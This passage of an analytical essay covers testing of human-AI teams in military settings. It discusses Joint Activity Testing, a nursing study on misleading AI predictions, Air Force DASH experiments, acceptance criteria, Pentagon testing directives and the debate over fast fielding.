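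Two systems can have the same average performance but fail in very different ways. *Joint Activity Testing*, which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods have developed at Ohio State University since 2020, is meant to reveal these differences. Testers choose cases that range from easy to very hard and have people work through them with and without the technology. They then plot the team's performance against case difficulty to find where it collapses.

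Suppose two aids go through such a test, with an equal number of cases at each level.

| Level of challenge | Team with aid A | Team with aid B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| Average | 85% | 85% |

A buyer who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer either aid. With the full table, an army that expects to work at level 4 would choose aid A, while one that never goes beyond level 3 would choose aid B.

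Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page offering the method to industry, calls this kind of collapse brittleness. It recommends plotting efficiency as well as accuracy, since a team may keep its accuracy in hard cases only by slowing down. If an air-defence crew was right every time but took three minutes, a graph of accuracy alone would not show the delay.

For a drone crew, "challenge" might mean the number of vehicles in view, the amount of dust, or how misleading the aid's advice is. Testers should rate the difficulty of each case before the trial, because if they rate it afterwards by how many people got the case wrong, performance will fall with difficulty by definition.

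Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say they designed the method to help testers anticipate situations outside the test set. A steady decline in performance gives some warning, but a sudden one may not. If the testers of aid B had stopped at level 3, they would have seen 98, 97 and 95 percent and probably expected a little over 90 percent at level 4. Testers therefore need to include cases harder than any they expect in service, and shouldn't rely on a curve to predict performance on cases they left out.

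### The nursing study

Morey, Rayo and Woods published a large application of the method in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part, while most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. Each person reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients with emergencies and low ratings to the others.

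Participants always had a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of it:

- no AI assistance
- a percentage from the AI, predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives results for people working with an AI whose predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

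A loss of more than 100 percent is possible because the researchers measured how well people told emergencies from other cases. Suppose people without AI rate emergencies three points higher than other cases on average. A 100 percent loss would reduce that gap to zero, and a 120 percent loss would put emergencies 0.6 points below the other cases. With the most misleading predictions, participants could therefore be more worried about safe patients than about those in danger.

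The annotations did little to prevent this. Used alone, they had the same effect, but more weakly. Adding them to the percentage made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

Participants followed the algorithm's misleading predictions on cases they would otherwise have judged correctly. People working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, so a tester who compared their separate results case by case might have expected people to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The researchers' analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that neither a lack of effort nor deliberate off-loading explains the results. Off-loading did seem to matter in Skitka's study, where the students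 also had to keep up with a joystick task.

Military testers could copy the design with little change. An air-defence console that gives each contact a threat score is similar to the nurses' display, because the operator can also see the height, speed and transponder reply that the score is based on. Testers could show some operators recorded tracks of known aircraft with scores that range from correct to badly misleading, and show other operators the same tracks without scores.

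The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, as with other experiments on students. An air-defence crew can also discuss a doubtful contact. The study had only ten cases, so a few patients determine the results at each extreme. Military conditions could make the effect larger, because an enemy who learns what misleads the software can deliberately produce more of it.

### DASH-3 and the missing joint result

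The US Air Force has publicised a different kind of comparison from its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams build AI planning tools and military operators try them in simulated battles. At DASH-3, in Las Vegas in September 2025, the tools proposed courses of action for problems such as attacking a distant target or protecting a disabled ship.

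An article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 percent were viable and tactically valid. The best machine solutions were up to 90 percent faster and 97 percent viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several qualifications from Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director. The organisers had deliberately given operators unfamiliar problems, a one-hour limit and a stressful setting. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 97 percent figure came from a single tool, whose developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing for it, so the headline comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance.

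Neither account gives the share of viable plans that operators produced *with* the tools. The closest information is a comment on DVIDS from a participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If operators had to complete those plans, the joint result depends on how well and how quickly they did so. The Air Force may have measured this without publishing it.

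A tool can score well in testing while crews still carry out many bad plans, because crews choose which of its plans to use. Suppose a tool offers ten plans for each problem, and each has an independent 97 percent chance of being viable. About 26 percent of the lists will contain at least one bad plan (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If crews choose at random, 3 percent of the chosen plans will be bad. But a plan's flaw may make it more attractive, as when a route is fast because it leaves out a necessary refuelling stop. If crews chose a bad plan whenever the list contained one, about 26 percent of the chosen plans would be bad.

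In the previous experiment, DASH-2, the software took about eight seconds to generate ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to generate three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. But Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who helped lead the programme, said that not all the machine's options were viable. The software might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. DASH-3 would have been a good test of whether operators catch that mistake, but its simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced some weather effects by hand, such as airfield closures.

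DASH-2 was designed to make the right comparison. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says the final demonstrations measured the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the software, but the figures it gives describe the software's output. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person would need nearly 17 hours to check 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each.

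Public reports of later experiments still don't fill the gap. In May 2026, the Air Force linked AI tools that identify objects, match weapons or other capabilities to them, and generate courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain who said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. That is a joint result, but it measures only speed, and Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes software used at another experiment in July to assess baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools as they happened. The article gives no accuracy figure for either set of runs.

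A joint accuracy figure is more important when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 percent of the time. A crew that sees a well-made plan to attack a vehicle may not think to ask whether the first tool identified the vehicle correctly. Testers could introduce a wrong identification at the start and count how many crews approve the final plan.

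### A worked acceptance criterion

Suppose an army wants to buy an aid that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. Operators without the aid label 85 percent of vehicles correctly. The aid is right in 90 percent of cases. Operators who use it are right 95 percent of the time when it is right and 50 percent of the time when it is wrong:

joint accuracy = (0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.905

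At 90.5 percent, the team is more accurate than either the operators or the aid alone, so it would pass even the stricter comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues used. In 1,000 cases, the team makes 95 errors, compared with 150 for operators alone. But 50 of those 95 errors occur in the 100 cases that the aid gets wrong. If operators without the aid are also right 85 percent of the time in those 100 cases, they would make only 15 errors there, which means the aid more than triples the errors in these cases while reducing errors overall.

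The average also depends on how often the aid is wrong, which may change after the army buys it. If the operators' accuracy rates stay the same, the team does better than operators alone only while the aid is right more than about 78 percent of the time. If enemy decoys reduced the aid's accuracy to 70 percent, the team would be right 81.5 percent of the time, which is worse than operators alone.

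Suppose testers had sorted the cases beforehand by how much of the vehicle was visible, with an equal number at each level. The aid makes all its mistakes when only a quarter of the vehicle is visible.

| Part of vehicle visible | Aid alone | Operators alone | Operators with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 87% | 95% |
| Three quarters | 100% | 86% | 95% |
| Half | 100% | 85% | 95% |
| One quarter | 60% | 82% | 77% |
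| Average | 90% | 85% | 90.5% |

An acceptance criterion for this aid could have three parts. The limits below are examples, and a buyer would derive the actual limits from the mission.

| What testers measure | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall result | At least 90%, and at least 3 points above operators alone | 90.5% against 85% | Pass |
| Result when the aid is wrong | No more than 10 points below operators alone on the same cases | 50% against 85% | Fail |
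| Decline with difficulty | No drop of more than 15 points between levels, and never more than 3 points below operators alone | An 18-point drop, to 5 points below operators alone | Fail |

To measure the effect of the aid's mistakes, testers have to give the cases it gets wrong to both groups, operators with the aid and operators without it. If those cases are blurred pictures that would mislead most people too, operators alone might score only 55 percent on them, and a score of 50 percent with the aid would be a small loss. The buyer should also set separate limits for the two kinds of error, because calling a civilian vehicle military could get people killed, while calling a military vehicle civilian could let an attacker through.

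The developer could meet this criterion without improving the algorithm. If the aid gave no label when only a quarter of the vehicle was visible, and operators then did as well as they do alone, the team would score 82 percent at that level and almost 92 percent overall. The largest drop between levels would be 13 points, and in this simplified example the aid would no longer make any mistakes. The same change would lower the developer's score under a contract that counted only the algorithm's correct labels. A trial would still have to confirm that operators don't take a missing label to mean "civilian", and that they remain as accurate as people who never had the aid.

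The buyer should choose the cases, keep them secret from the developer, and supply the data in the form units will receive. The best tool at DASH-3 used data that its developers had prepared by hand. A score obtained that way applies in service only if someone there will prepare the data the same way.

In a trial with 300 judgements, an aid that is right 90 percent of the time would be wrong in only about 30. Testers could get more of these cases by adding operators, without making anyone suspicious. If they instead show each operator more of the aid's mistakes, they should calculate the overall result from the expected mix of cases, as in the formula above, rather than averaging all the judgements in the trial.

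### Cost, varied crews, blame and updates

Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge in the AI Frontiers article that their joint testing method is slower and much more expensive than running an algorithm on stored images, and that it requires expertise. They are developing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. The *EDGE* programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, similarly aimed to make tests of operator displays fast and repeatable enough for ordinary development work.

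Until such tools are available, a buyer can control the cost by first trying a prototype with a few operators and saving the full acceptance trial for systems that do well. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes cheaper options that hospitals already have, such as trying products on their own clinical scenarios or in test deployments before they commit to a contract. A full joint trial may still be too expensive for software that sorts maintenance requests. For software that helps choose targets, the buyer should compare the cost of the trial with the cost of finding a problem after fielding.

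A developer's result also depends on which operators take part. Developers might complain about this, so the contract should specify the operators. According to the National Academies, a system's "context of use" includes the users, their activities, the division of work and the range of situations, and a contract could define each of these for the trial. Testers should assign operators at random to work with or without the aid, or have everyone do both with different but equally difficult cases, so that a strong group doesn't make the product look better than it is.

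An average across operators can also hide crews that do badly when the aid is wrong. If half the crews are right 80 percent of the time in those cases and the other half only 20 percent, the average is 50 percent, but no crew performs at that level. The buyer could require at least nine crews in ten to meet a minimum. Choosing veterans for the trial or the job won't solve the problem, because Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

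Blame is harder to settle because, when a team fails, the developer can point to poor training and the army can point to a misleading display. Little evidence exists on how to resolve such disputes. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of a field with similar problems, found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after AI-related errors.

A contract can at least settle in advance who must act. The army could promise to supply operators who have completed an agreed course of, say, 20 hours. If they fail the trial, the developer has to improve the product or propose a longer course at its own expense, and the new version goes through the trial again with new operators. If the army later sends people to units after only five hours of training, it takes responsibility for the difference. This would also make it harder for officials to dismiss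 a failed test as a training problem to fix later, as they did with Patriot.

Testers can help find the cause of poor joint performance by comparing the aid's and the operators' separate scores with their joint score. If the aid falls below its specification, the developer needs to fix it. If the aid meets its specification, but operators do well alone and badly with it, testers can run further trials with a different display or more training to see which helps.

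Frequent updates raise the most difficult objection, because an acceptance result applies only to the version that crews used. At DASH-2, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. An army wouldn't want to wait months for that improvement, but it couldn't run a full trial every two weeks either.

It could instead keep a fixed set of cases and run each new version on them without operators. The cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are more important than the total score. Suppose an update to the vehicle aid raises its accuracy from 90 to 95 percent, but its mistakes now occur at every level of visibility. Operators who have learned to double-check only the partly hidden vehicles may miss the new mistakes on vehicles in plain view. The contract could require a small joint trial whenever mistakes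 appear in a new kind of case, or when the developer changes the display or the aid's role. Operators in that trial should already have used the old version long enough to form habits.

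## Official requirements and the record of operational testing

The two main US documents on testing military AI tell testers to examine operators and machines together, but neither document sets a pass mark for the joint result, such as the one drafted above for the vehicle aid, or mentions handoffs.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, though their software may mark or rank possible targets. It doesn't cover unarmed aircraft or software that isn't part of a weapon. The hypothetical target-recognition aid would therefore be covered on an armed drone but not on an unarmed one, even if artillery fired at whatever the unarmed drone's operators reported.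 *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new official definition.

The directive's definition of failure includes faulty human-machine interaction and human error, as well as malfunctions, jamming and decoys. A team-level failure therefore counts as a failure of the weapon. The directive also requires tests to be realistic, allow for an enemy who adapts, and include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour.

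The rules on updates come closest to dealing with mode confusion. After a weapon's first operational test, testers must check software changes for new operating states. Changes to the *state transition matrix*, which describes how the system can move between states, may require a new operational test of the whole system. In the earlier armed aircraft example, an update that caused a transfer to clear the pilot's hold would be such a change. The directive calls for testers to establish how the system behaves in its new state, but not whether operators know about the change.

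Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the weapon's interface, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to let operators exercise appropriate judgement. The directive sets no minimum number of operators and no conditions for this demonstration, so one well-briefed crew might be enough.

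Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons. Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the department must then notify Congress within 30 days and explain why.

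According to CSIS, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early October. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law. The bill would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

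### The manual for operational testers

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 2024, deals more directly with the joint system. It requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. An obvious way to test this is to introduce abnormal events during a trial. Test plans must also cover conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, and use simulation for rare and dangerous ones.

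The manual calls for evaluating how effective the human-machine team is, but it doesn't require a comparison with operators working alone. Its "workload" measure could also mislead testers, because the manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, while human-factors researchers normally use the word for the demands on the operator. A tester could report how many images an aid processes in an hour and still not know whether its operator was overwhelmed. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so a careful tester would measure both the system's capacity and the demands on the operator.

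| | Joint result | Off-nominal conditions | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior reviewers check that operators can exercise judgement, but there is no required score | Enemy countermeasures and unanticipated behaviour | Not named |
| Manual 5000.101 | Testers evaluate the team's effectiveness, without a set baseline or pass mark | Conditions outside expected limits, and users' reactions to unexpected behaviour | Not named |

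The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers an aid trained on labelled pictures of vehicles, but not a language model that drafts a list of targets. General rules on operational testing still apply to the language model.

The manual relies partly on the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer for test methods, whose office issues guidance and best practices, including a framework for testing human-systems integration. This guidance can help testers design good trials, but a programme short of time can set it aside more easily than it could a requirement.

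The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The principle of understanding requires the relevant people to appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and the principle of responsibility requires clearly defined means of human control. The principles themselves don't set a joint score for the human and machine, and they don't mention injected faults or handoffs. Much depends on how British testers apply them. Testers could check understanding with a questionnaire, or they could have a controller take over an armed aircraft and see whether the controller notices that the hold is no longer in place.

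### What operational tests have found

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent authority on operational testing, reports to Congress every year. Its report for 2022 includes one of the clearest public examples of soldiers and equipment performing poorly together. The Army had tested IVAS 1.0, a headset that adds maps, night vision and other information to a soldier's view. Soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with the headset than with their usual equipment, and most reported symptoms such as eyestrain, headaches or nausea.

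Neither a bench test of the display nor a shooting test without the headset could have revealed this drop in performance. The Army found it by comparing soldiers who used the new equipment with soldiers who used the old, which is the same baseline that a joint acceptance criterion needs. The result doesn't show why performance fell, though. The extra information may have distracted some soldiers, and others may have felt sick.

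The XM157, a rifle sight that measures the distance to a target and calculates where to aim, is a less clear case. In its report for 2024, DOT&E found that soldiers rated the sight's usability as below average or failing. The sight was also unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure, so the poor ratings may partly reflect unreliable equipment. DOT&E's 2025 report, released on 13 March 2026, covers the sight again (Soldier Systems, *DOT&E Report on Next Generation Squad Weapons, Ammunition and Fire Control*, 2026).

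Finding a problem in a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it, as the Army's experience with Patriot showed.

These cases show that tests with ordinary soldiers can expose poor joint performance, but not how often such tests miss it. DOT&E also produces a controlled version of its annual report with details that it withholds from the public. Hiding a sensor's weaknesses from an enemy is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a trial included a convincing false cue or a failed handoff. The headset and rifle sight cases also provide little evidence about AI that recommends targets, and the published DASH results don't fill that gap.

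### Cuts at the test office

According to GAO (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E on 27 May 2025 to reduce its workforce and eliminate redundant functions and those not required by law. His memo allowed the office 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. A year later, GAO concluded that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

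The cuts came as more programmes were using the *middle tier of acquisition*, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the office had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In June 2026 the office was still analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

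The armed services' own test agencies plan and run the trials, so the cuts did not directly cancel any. DOT&E approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and evaluates the results. With fewer people to read each plan, the office may be less likely to ask why all the operators were instructors, or why the aid never made a mistake. However, GAO's finding is about the office's capacity and includes no example of a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught.

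### Thirty days to adopt a model

The Pentagon sped up AI adoption further with a strategy released in January 2026. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). It also requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release.

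The board can't waive the legal requirement to test major weapons in realistic operations with typical users. But the requirement to check whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour comes from the manual, which is department policy, and the board appears able to waive it. A weapon could then pass a realistic field test in which its software never made a convincing mistake. This is inferred from the board's powers, not from a waiver it has granted.

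Thirty days is enough for a useful trial if the simulator, scenarios and crews are ready. At two crews a day, testers could test 24 crews in 12 working days. A trial of that size would probably reveal a common problem but could not rule out a rare one.

Repeating this for every model would be much harder. On 1 May the department increased the number of frontier AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each company released three models a year, and each trial needed 24 crews who had not seen the test events before, the department would need 576 crews a year. It would therefore have to reserve full trials for the models and uses that could do the most harm.

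NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon and intelligence officials to develop standard methods for testing and evaluating AI within 120 days, a deadline that fell on 3 October. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, says the White House will review the methods before publication "where appropriate". Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum did not specify which office is responsible for ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, or direct any money to that work.

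### The dispute over fielding speed

Supporters of fast fielding argue that delay carries its own risk, a point Hegseth made in a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh that risk alongside the risk of using a system. If testing suggests that the risk of use is low or manageable, officials should grant interim approval while they complete the paperwork. The memo also says that acquiring or testing a system doesn't count as success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely.

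An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose a new defence would save two lives a month at a base under attack, and a full trial would take three months. Waiting for the trial would mean six more deaths. Suppose also that the system might have a hidden fault, which the trial would find but which would otherwise cause eight deaths before units discovered it. Fielding the system at once is better if the chance of such a fault is below 6/8, or 75 percent. At a quiet base, where the system would save one life every five months, waiting would mean 0.6 more deaths, and the threshold drops to 7.5 percent. The chance of a hidden fault is the hardest number to estimate, and even a short trial with a few crews would help estimate it.

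Supporters also say that real units find problems that staged tests miss, and the failure of the diabetic eye-disease system in Thai clinics is good evidence for this. GAO has criticised the Pentagon's formal process on similar grounds. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO's auditors found the department's policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and getting regular feedback from users.

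But this evidence supports early contact with users, which a unit can have in an exercise. It doesn't show that combat is better than a trial for finding faults. The National Academies note that the researchers in Thailand recommended field studies before and alongside formal performance tests. The Pentagon planned to demonstrate its priority AI projects by July 2026, and those demonstrations might have supplied better evidence for fast fielding. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed that deadline and has not said how the projects are going.

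Early use also reveals some failures better than others. A crew will report a frozen console or a boat that does not respond to commands, but it cannot report a vehicle that both the aid and the operator overlooked. A wrong label may also go unnoticed if a strike destroys the evidence. The US campaign in Iran included 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If all of them had relied on the same software, and one in 1,000 had gone wrong for the same reason, there would have been about 13 such cases, more than an ordinary-sized trial could produce. But the military could have learned only from those it discovered and traced to the software.

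Critics worry that operators will first encounter these failures in combat. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The study of nurses supports this concern with measured evidence, which testimony alone does not provide. Nurses given misleading AI predictions made worse decisions even though they had the final say.

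Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Companies have since released newer models, so those rates may be out of date. The benchmark also tested the models without analysts, so it can't show how many of the false answers analysts would catch.

Patriot is stronger evidence for the critics, because in combat its crews encountered a weakness that was already known. The strike on the school in Minab is less clear evidence, since an outdated database could have caused it without AI.

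Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon was right to remove old barriers to fast adoption, but argue that rushed evaluation can defeat its purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then stop using it. Dzindolet and colleagues' finding that unexplained errors cause distrust supports part of this argument.

The two sides also need to settle when one unit can rely on another's results. Under the counter-drone memo, officials must use existing test results from other services to speed up approvals, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule makes sense for tests of whether a radio interferes with other equipment, because the results don't depend on who is using it. But a system that one service's crews use safely after two weeks of training might confuse another's crews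 who have had only two days. Officials could treat a large difference in training as a material change and require a short trial with the new crews.

### Testing in use

Continuous testing could give both sides much of what they want, and the Pentagon already requires it for some systems. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which does not apply to generative AI, requires tests to keep pace with updates and continue after fielding. Programmes must plan how to monitor the system and decide in advance what will trigger another test. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear.

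Testers often run new software on live data without showing its output to operators. This is safe, but it is still a component test, because operators can't follow or overlook cues they never see. To measure joint performance, units have to use the software, and they could start with tasks where someone can correct a mistake before it does harm. A drone unit might spend a month using a target-recognition aid for surveillance before anyone fires based on its reports.

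During that month, a second team could search a random sample of the video without the aid. If the team finds 40 vehicles that the first operators did not report, 30 of them without boxes, testers have a minimum count of the omissions that units would never report themselves. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards. Testers could similarly add vehicles without boxes to surveillance video and count how many of them the operators report, as long as they correct each report before it reaches a commander.

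This works less well for weapons, because the first mistake can kill someone. Crews therefore need a trial with wrong cues and handoffs before the first live use. If a threat is too urgent for even a short trial, commanders could approve the weapon for a limited time in a mode that requires an operator to authorise each shot. The operator could still make a commission error, so testers should run the trial during that period and use its results to decide whether to renew the approval.

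This work requires people to inspect video, run trials and read logs, but the test office has lost about half its staff. The National Academies found in 2022 that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking whether its AI models still suited changing conditions, and recommended that the Air Force create a dedicated workforce to maintain the models. Someone outside the programme also needs the authority to withdraw an update when tests show that crews can't catch its mistakes, or the test results may have as little effect as the warnings about Patriot did.
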